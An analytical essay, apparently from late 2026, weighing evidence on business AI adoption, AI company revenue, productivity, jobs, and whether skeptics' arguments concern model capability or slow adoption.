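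Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they can still come from an unrepresentative sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, and if so it describes Ramp's customers rather than all businesses. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) gives Ramp's number as 55.9 percent, up 0.62 percentage points in a month. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and got a higher figure.

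| Source of the figure | Date | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census series in Kent Applied | Oct. 2026 | US employers | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | Any business function | 32% |
| Worker survey in Federal Reserve | Nov. 2025 | People in the US labor force | Generative AI | 41% |
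| Ramp, in Freedom Bunker | Sept. 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published early 2026 | Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed, in Federal Reserve | Nov. 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | AI of any kind | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | Aug. 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its program | AI of any kind | 86% |
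| McKinsey, in Fullstory | 2026 | Survey respondents' organizations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

A 2023 forecast that half of American businesses would use AI by late 2026 would be right by four of these measures (five with Ramp's, if paying for AI counts as using it) and badly wrong by the Census Bureau's. The Census survey is the best measure for tracking how widely businesses use AI over time, because it has a large, representative sample and repeats the same question. By that measure, adoption is growing steadily, and quickly compared with electric motors, which took decades to spread.

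### How much work involves AI

Many people use AI at work, but only for a small share of their hours. The National reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of working hours by August 2025, above the 0.5 to 3.5 percent that an earlier study estimated for August 2024. The present figure is probably higher, because software that can carry out long tasks on its own has spread since August 2025. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

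Firms that use AI tend to use it in only a few places. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of businesses used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Fleming cites MIT research on the large companies in the S&P 500. In 2025, half of the technology companies had built AI deeply into their business processes. Fewer than 6 percent of the non-technology companies had done so, and almost half were still running advanced pilot projects.

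The share of work hours that involve AI gives a rough estimate of its possible effect on productivity. If AI raised output by 25 percent in those hours, as the earlier study seems to have assumed, using it in 5.7 percent of all work hours would make the whole economy about 1.4 percent more productive. Spread over the nearly three years between ChatGPT's release and August 2025, that is about half a percentage point a year. An effect of that size would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars but hard to see in national statistics. It would be smaller if workers spent the time they saved on something other than work.

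### Has revenue reached a plateau?

AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which was fourteen times the revenue in the first half of 2025. ChatGPT's audience has also grown unusually fast for a consumer product. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

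OpenAI's figures are less firm than Anthropic's because it has not published accounts of this kind. The most common figure is a *run rate*, which projects revenue from a recent short period over a full year. OpenAI's version adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on the record that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, which relays another Journal report. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, so when sales are rising, a run rate can exceed even the latest quarter's annualized revenue by about 25%.

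Press reports in late September put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion, but two weeks later the number turned out to be about $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue. The higher figure apparently included money that went to companies reselling OpenAI's models. Anyone who compared a forecast with the first report would have overstated the surprise by about $20 billion.

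By the end of 2026 several commentators were claiming that AI companies' revenue had stopped growing. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026), published in October, lists quarterly revenue of $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, and estimates that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. A quarter's revenue can be 45 percent higher than the previous quarter's even if monthly revenue is flat throughout it. For example, monthly revenue of $3.0, $3.8 and $4.8 billion from April to June, then $5.6 billion in each of the next three months, would produce the last two quarterly totals. These monthly figures are invented for illustration, and Blodget's monthly figures are his own estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in late July to about $74 billion by mid-October (Inc. Russia, 2026). That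 would be a rise of 14 percent in under three months, which is slow for Anthropic but very fast for almost any other company of its size.

OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. Reuters could not immediately verify the claim. The Journal's sources blamed a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Some of the expected revenue may have gone to its rival. Freedom Bunker cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two companies rose to nearly 60 percent after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Flat sales at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI in general.

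SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that, in Ramp's data from more than 85,000 American businesses, AI spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. Across the wider group, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found almost no growth in August and September in spending on *tokens*, the units of text by which AI developers charge. Businesses kept buying more tokens, and he attributes the flat spending mainly to lower prices.

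If the average price per token falls by 30 percent, customers have to buy 43 percent more tokens to spend the same amount, so revenue can plateau while use grows rapidly. Customers can also switch to cheaper models. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more than a third of business token use, up from 23 percent a year earlier.

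Revenue growth slowed sharply in the second half of 2026, and Ramp's total for early October was only 1.5 percent above its August peak. But these data cover two or three months, and some come from unnamed sources. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole filing, expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The evidence that revenue growth slowed is stronger than the evidence that use has plateaued.

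Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely AI has spread, because a few customers provide most of it. According to Ramp, 1 percent of companies account for 80 percent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies cut their spending, revenue could fall even as more firms started using AI.

### From faster work to more output

Many customers of AI companies can't yet say what they got for their money. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner of human resources executives at which one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of its value. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37 percent of respondents reported any positive effect from AI on operating profit, a share that has hardly changed in a year. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, points out that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside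 the seven largest technology firms.

Productivity gains may not raise a firm's profit, since competition can force it to pass the savings on to customers. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about productivity directly, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected it at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three. Individual workers were a little more positive about AI's effect so far. In a US survey of about 1,100 people from late 2025, which Conversable Economist summarizes, 19 percent said AI made them more productive in their daily tasks and 4 percent said it did so significantly.

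Software development can show in more detail where productivity gains are lost, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues linked AI to 2.09 times as many *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but that releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent and downloads didn't rise to match. If the 180 and 30 percent increases applied to the same developers, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

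There are at least three possible explanations. One is that people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to build, which creates a bottleneck. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not figuring out what to do with it. Another is that the 180 percent figure measures activity rather than output, since a developer with an AI assistant may split the same work into more pieces or write code that nobody needs.

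The third explanation is that downloads miss some of the output. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Such software may never appear in a public store. People also have limited time to try new programs, so total downloads might stay flat even if the programs got better.

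The results from He and colleagues and from Demirer, Musolff and Yang are compatible because they measure different stages of the same work. The effect on activity is large and fast, while the effect on finished software is positive but several times smaller. Nobody has yet measured the value to users well.

### Jobs

Few employers report cutting jobs because of AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of the small businesses using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6 percent had cut positions because of it and 5 percent had added them. The share reporting AI-related job decreases in the Census working paper was 2 percent, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. These answers can miss slower changes, because an employer who leaves a junior position unfilled may not think of it as a cut, or may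 not know whether AI was the reason.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect. They linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours, which don't depend on employers' opinions. They then compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers who adopted them and workers who didn't, and for workplaces that encouraged their use and workplaces that didn't. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time.

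Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford, use records from the payroll company ADP to study employment in occupations exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, they find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is 19 percent below that of their peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't claim that AI is reducing employment overall.

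The two studies can both be right. The Danish study estimates what happened, up to 2024, to people who had jobs and began using chatbots. It can't detect effects shared by adopters and non-adopters, or effects on people who weren't hired and so couldn't adopt chatbots at work. It also predates the coding agents of 2026. The Stanford study covers young people's chances of being employed and uses more recent data.

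But the Stanford study measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, not how much its workers use AI. Anything else that hurt young workers in the exposed occupations would also widen the gap. For example, technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose, and software development is among the most exposed occupations. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, but not those that affect a single occupation. The gap is also relative. If employment fell from 100 to 90 in the exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 111 in the others, the gap would be 19 percent, although the exposed jobs had lost only 10 percent.

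AI has had no visible effect yet on employment among older workers or on employment as a whole. The employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI is large enough to worry about, but its cause is still uncertain.

### National productivity

American labor productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. According to Fleming, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.5 percent in the year to the end of 2025, and the first estimate for the year to early 2026 was 2.9 percent. The latest release, from November 5, 2026, covers the third quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth from the same quarter a year earlier. The yearly figure is steadier, and it is about equal to the average since the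 end of 2019 (2.2 percent) and above the average from 2007 to 2019 (1.5 percent).

The third-quarter figures are preliminary. In the same release, the Bureau revised second-quarter growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the half a point a year that AI might have contributed by the rough calculation above.

Even when productivity figures are final, connecting them with AI takes further evidence. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that productivity growth picked up because firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Output grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, while growth in hours slowed.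 In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Growth in hours later slowed the most in the industries that had held on to the most workers.

Growth in hours would also slow if AI were replacing labor, so Luck checks whether the industries most exposed to AI reduced their hours. He tries six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicts which industries reduced hours or had faster productivity growth. This is good evidence that AI was not the main cause of the productivity pickup that began in 2022. The timing also suggests this, since fewer than 4 percent of firms were using AI in October 2023, as measured by the old Census question. Luck's results are weaker evidence about the present, because the detailed industry data on productivity end in 2024.

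The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. Luck reports that this measure grew by 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. If AI had already made the economy much more efficient, we would expect this TFP measure to have grown faster.

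AI could still have had an effect even if the figure is near zero. TFP leaves out gains from added equipment such as data centers, and the J-curve can hold it down while firms reorganize. AI might also have added half a point while something else subtracted the same amount, leaving the total near zero.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, Kansas City Fed, 2026) compares industries' AI use with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries (R² = 0.19). But they accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose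 more than the information industry's, although manufacturers report using AI less.

The 2-point difference is too large to be the effect of AI alone. In those years, 4 to 10 percent of firms told the Bureau they used AI. If each 10 points of adoption added 2 points of growth, AI would have added roughly 1 to 2 points a year to growth in the whole economy when it was involved in only a few percent of working hours. More likely, the industries that adopted AI first were already growing fast. The four that contributed most to growth after 2022, including information and professional services, also led in the 2010s. That would explain why Çakır Melek and Miller find a link between AI use and growth while Luck finds no link between AI exposure and a change in growth.

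This evidence is consistent with AI having added nothing to productivity growth and with it having added half a percentage point a year. To narrow the range, economists would need industry data for 2025 and 2026, when many more firms were using AI, and a better count of the hours in which people use it. Luck, who doubts that a productivity boom has begun, wants the government to spend more on collecting such data.

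## Does the skeptics' evidence concern what models can do?

Skeptics of AI cite flat productivity, programmers who worked more slowly with AI, failed company pilots and low test scores. These measure different things, and two questions help to sort them. The *use question* is whether a finding would change if people used the same model everywhere and used it well. The *model question* is whether it would change if the model improved but people kept using it as they do now.

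A finding points to adoption if the answer is yes only to the use question. For example, only a small share of work hours involves AI, and a better model wouldn't raise that share if nobody changed their habits. A finding points to capability if the answer is yes only to the model question, as when a model fails a well-run test, because wider use can't change that result. For many findings, the answer to both questions is yes. A company's profit could rise because its staff used today's models better, or because they used better models in the same way. Here, findings about profit, output, wages or jobs count as economic effects, and any other finding with two yeses counts as "mixed".

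Both questions need limits. A good enough model would change almost anything, so the question about models covers only plausible improvements, such as next year's models. Better prompts or tools in a test count toward capability.

Selective quotation could produce any tally, so this section uses a set of texts chosen beforehand. The set covers six positions: those of the economists Acemoglu and Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the futurist Ramez Naam, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who write together. It also includes three much-cited studies.

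### Reliability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart of their time horizons on software tasks. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and many people on social media panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and that "the key problem with GenAI has been reliability". At an 80 percent success rate, the same model's horizon is about three hours.

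This is a claim about capability, which is always stated at some level of reliability. Pointing to slow adoption doesn't rebut it, because if a firm won't use a model because it fails one task in five, the failure rate explains the slow adoption.

Marcus also thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. That matters for whether the trend will last, but not for what the systems can do now, since people use the models with those tools.

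In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, Naam concludes that "the real world is messier." The evidence comes from real work at OpenAI, which had disclosed how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. They completed 86 percent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of the year, the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the period as a whole.

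Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a four-hour job consists of sixteen 15-minute steps and a model gets each step right 86 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model gets the whole job right 9 percent of the time (0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.09). At 99 percent per step, it would get the whole job right 85 percent of the time. Models catch some of their own errors, so their real success rates on long jobs are probably higher than this calculation suggests.

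Naam compares OpenAI's 15 minutes with benchmark horizons of about 4 hours for its GPT-5.6 Sol model (16 times as long) and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra (44 times). But he extrapolated both horizons from a general capability index, and nobody measured them. The measured horizon in his comparison, three hours for Mythos Preview, is 12 times as long as OpenAI's figure and belongs to another company's model. A researcher may also step in after five minutes just to save time, so a human intervention doesn't always mean the model failed. Naam concedes that the comparison isn't like for like. His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), adds data from Google and puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

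OpenAI's researchers presumably know how to use their own models, so a better model would probably change the 15-minute figure more than better use would, which makes the figure evidence about capability. His other piece of evidence is a chart published by Anthropic, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the company's research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. A company that requires a person to supervise every task would report zero autonomous completions however capable its model was, so this evidence counts as mixed.

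Some evidence also supports the other side. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, in which METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in the company's AI progress to AI itself. METR calls this a guess, and much of the data behind it is not public.

### Do test results carry over to other work?

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns adoption, but their "capability-reliability gap" is a claim about models, and so is their complaint that the bar exam doesn't test the work of a lawyer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, similarly objects that METR's software tasks can all be scored automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6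 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

These objections are good reasons not to assume that a model with a sixteen-hour horizon can do sixteen hours of any office job. They remove evidence that the capability is high, but showing that it is low would require a better test.

The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves. This broader claim is about the limits of a whole type of model, so adoption figures can't confirm or refute it.

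Hanson's version, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026, is about how far skill in one field helps in others. He accepts that AI has made large gains in math and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But he bets that AIs with superhuman skill in those fields "could not actually learn how to do most other tasks that much faster", and that they would take decades to spread through the economy. The first claim is about capability and the second is about diffusion, but the second depends partly on the first, since models that have to learn each trade separately will also enter each one separately.

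Some evidence counts against the first half. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how models did on over 6,000 work tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement rather than sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. But they chose text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, so their result can't show whether progress extends to other kinds of work.

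Acemoglu also makes a claim about generalization when he expects less from AI on "hard-to-learn" tasks. His formula has both capability and adoption inputs, so he appears under both in the table below.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a better example of the kind of test Witkin's objection calls for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI agents could complete work that clients had paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

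An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects, and GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* took the result as a correction to exaggerated claims about automation, which was fair at the time. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1 percent.) Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

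Some of the rise came from a better setup. Each model now has up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticizes its work, so the old and new scores are less comparable.

The evaluators gave Fable 5 a computing budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the whole budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the professionals' average price. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit. But a client would also have to sort the good results from the bad ones.

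That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while people scored it at 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

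The index also supports Marcus's point about METR's chart covering only software. On freelance projects, the models did no worse on work that takes people longer, so there is no meaningful time horizon to calculate.

The index measures capability, so skeptics are right to cite it. Clients' habits don't affect its scores, and better models have raised them sixfold in under a year. Fable 5 still failed on 84 percent of the projects, but the earlier score of 2.5 percent is out of date because it describes the agents of 2025. Even a high score would leave room for doubt, because the projects are well-defined and self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that it wouldn't show that AI can do a digital job from end to end.

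### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the experiment that skeptics cite most often, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for nearly all of the 246 tasks. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

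Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39 percent among economists and 38 percent among machine learning researchers. The gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI.

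Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The models were also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

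The slowdown in the trial reflects both what the AI could do and how the programmers used it. A more reliable model would have wasted less of their time. But they were also free to leave the AI off, and would have had little or no slowdown if they had used it only where it helped. Practice did not clearly help over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Becker and colleagues call the slowdown "some evidence" that capability in real work is lower than benchmarks suggest. They also warn that it doesn't show AI is useless elsewhere, and think large gains are possible on new projects or unfamiliar code.

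Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took less time with AI, but the intervals for both groups of programmers included zero. The estimate was 18 percent less time (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, and 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more) for the new recruits.

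The real speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

For example, a programmer might have ten two-hour tasks, four of which AI would shorten to half an hour each. AI would make no difference to the other six, so it would save 6 of the 20 hours, or 30 percent. But if the programmer left those four tasks out of the experiment to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the experiment would find no saving.

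METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound and very weak evidence about the size of the change. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. The follow-up's evidence is mixed for the same reasons as the original trial's. Together, the two studies suggest that the 19 percent slowdown no longer describes these programmers, but they don't establish how much AI now speeds them up.

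### The pilots that failed

The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA initiative at MIT's Media Lab. In an early article on the report, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while most of the others had little or no measurable effect on profit. According to Fortune (2025), stock market investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, a conclusion the research didn't support.

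The sample was small and not random. Estrada mentions 150 interviews, but the report lists interviews at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of about 300 public AI projects.

The 95 percent figure also has the wrong denominator for a failure rate, because it includes organizations that never ran a pilot. In the NANDA report, 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI systems built for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. One in four organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, the 5 percent is two or three organizations.

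Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day could easily fall short. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, pointed out that the NANDA researchers weren't consistent about this standard. Elsewhere they give deployment rates of 33 percent for tools that companies built themselves and 67 percent for tools they bought.

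The same research suggests that many employees found AI useful. According to another Fortune article (2025), workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 percent had official subscriptions.

The NANDA researchers partly blamed the tools, because most didn't remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked. That might be a limit on capability, or a firm might be able to fix it with better software around the same model. The 95 percent figure doesn't show which. It is a rough estimate of an economic effect, and the sample is too weak to support the exact number.

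### Revenue and programmers' wages

Hanson's post also says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued far below what their spending would justify. This is evidence about adoption, because a better model wouldn't raise revenue if customers bought the same amount at the same price.

His argument about wages is more interesting. If AI had made programmers much more productive, he would expect their total pay (the number of programmers times their wages) to have risen noticeably. It hasn't, so he infers that AI hasn't improved their productivity much.

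The inference depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer can produce and wages stay the same. If customers want three times as much software, firms need 50 percent more programmers, and total pay rises by the same proportion. If customers want only 50 percent more software, both fall by a quarter. If they want twice as much, neither changes, even though productivity has doubled.

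Demand also takes time to respond. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that many software engineers had found it obvious for only about a year that AI agents should have large effects, and that most firms hadn't yet made an annual hiring plan with that in mind. Flat pay is therefore weak evidence about programmers' productivity and even weaker evidence about what the models can do.

### The tally

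| Source | Outcome or claim | Models | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks that AI can help with, and savings per task | Language models of 2023 | Capability |
| Acemoglu | Share of those tasks worth automating | Computer vision | Adoption |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Bar exam is a poor test of legal work | GPT-4 (2023) | Capability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Few work hours involve AI | Generative AI of 2024 | Adoption |
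| Marcus | Low reliability on long software tasks | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Capability |
| Naam | OpenAI research tasks done without help | OpenAI models, January–July 2026 | Capability |
| Naam | No Anthropic research tasks done autonomously | Claude models of 2026 | Mixed |
| LeCun | No path to human-level intelligence | Large language models in general | Capability |
| Hanson, in Overcoming Bias | Math and coding skills don't carry over | Leading models of 2026 | Capability |
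| Hanson, in Overcoming Bias | AI companies' revenue | Leading models of 2026 | Adoption |
| Hanson, in Overcoming Bias | Little improvement in most other jobs | Leading models of 2026 | Economic effect |
| Hanson, in Overcoming Bias | Programmers' total pay | Leading models of 2026 | Economic effect |
| Becker and colleagues | Time per programming task | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | Mixed |
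| METR | Time per programming task | Tools of late 2025 | Mixed |
| NANDA report | Effect of pilots on productivity and profit | Tools of early 2025 | Economic effect |
| Center for AI Safety | Freelance projects done to a professional standard | Agents from 2025 to Fable 5 (2026) | Capability |

Of the sixteen entries, seven concern capability, three concern adoption, three concern economic effects, and three are mixed. Twelve of the entries come from the six positions. Half of those twelve concern capability, and each position includes at least one capability claim, so it would be wrong to dismiss these skeptics for confusing slow adoption with weak models.

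The proportions depend on the choice of texts. Two of the six entries for the two economists, Acemoglu and Hanson, concern capability, while four of the six entries for the other four positions do. A set of business surveys and productivity studies would have almost no capability entries. The count also depends on how finely arguments are divided. Splitting Marcus's post into separate points on reliability, software and general intelligence would add two more entries.

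The capability entries also differ in age. Acemoglu's inputs and the bar exam result date from 2023, so they are poor guides to the models of late 2026. Marcus, Naam, Hanson and LeCun argue about current models or the whole approach, and answering them requires evidence about what models can do.

### Revenue and user counts as proof of capability

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake if they treat popularity or sales as proof of what models can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI use at close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, and estimates the benefit to American consumers at $172 billion a year. These figures measure adoption and economic effect, not how well models perform tasks. A company can double its users by giving a product away, and the mammogram software spread widely without helping doctors find more cancer.

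Revenue was an especially poor guide to capability in the second half of 2026. Growth in AI companies' sales slowed sharply from July, but by September OpenAI had reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Even if only the first proof holds up, someone who judged capability by sales would have concluded that progress had slowed while AI was solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

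## Have forecasters been surprised in the same direction by capability and by economic effect?

Many people have the impression that AI models have improved faster than expected while their usefulness has lagged behind. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Testing this requires forecasts of both that people recorded in advance. There are several forecasts of capability but far fewer of adoption or economic effect, and most of those can't be checked until 2030.

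### A tournament that began in 2019

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions and prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a probability distribution for each question. Suppose the distribution gives a 90 percent chance that the best score on a benchmark will be below 80, and the best score turns out to be 80. That outcome is at the 90th percentile of the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased and have the right spread, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, outcomes bunch near the top.

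Prieto checked for bunching with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap, across all percentiles, between the share of outcomes at or below a percentile and the share expected if outcomes were spread evenly. With 69 questions, the gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. It didn't, so the tournament as a whole showed no significant bias.

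But opposite biases can cancel out in a pooled test. If half of the outcomes averaged the 67th percentile and the other half the 33rd, the two halves together could be spread evenly. Something like this seems to have happened, since forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by so little that chance could explain it. There is stronger evidence that benchmarks and economic indicators differed from each other. That difference was significant in a regression, although the confidence intervals for the two categories overlapped by 2 percentage points.

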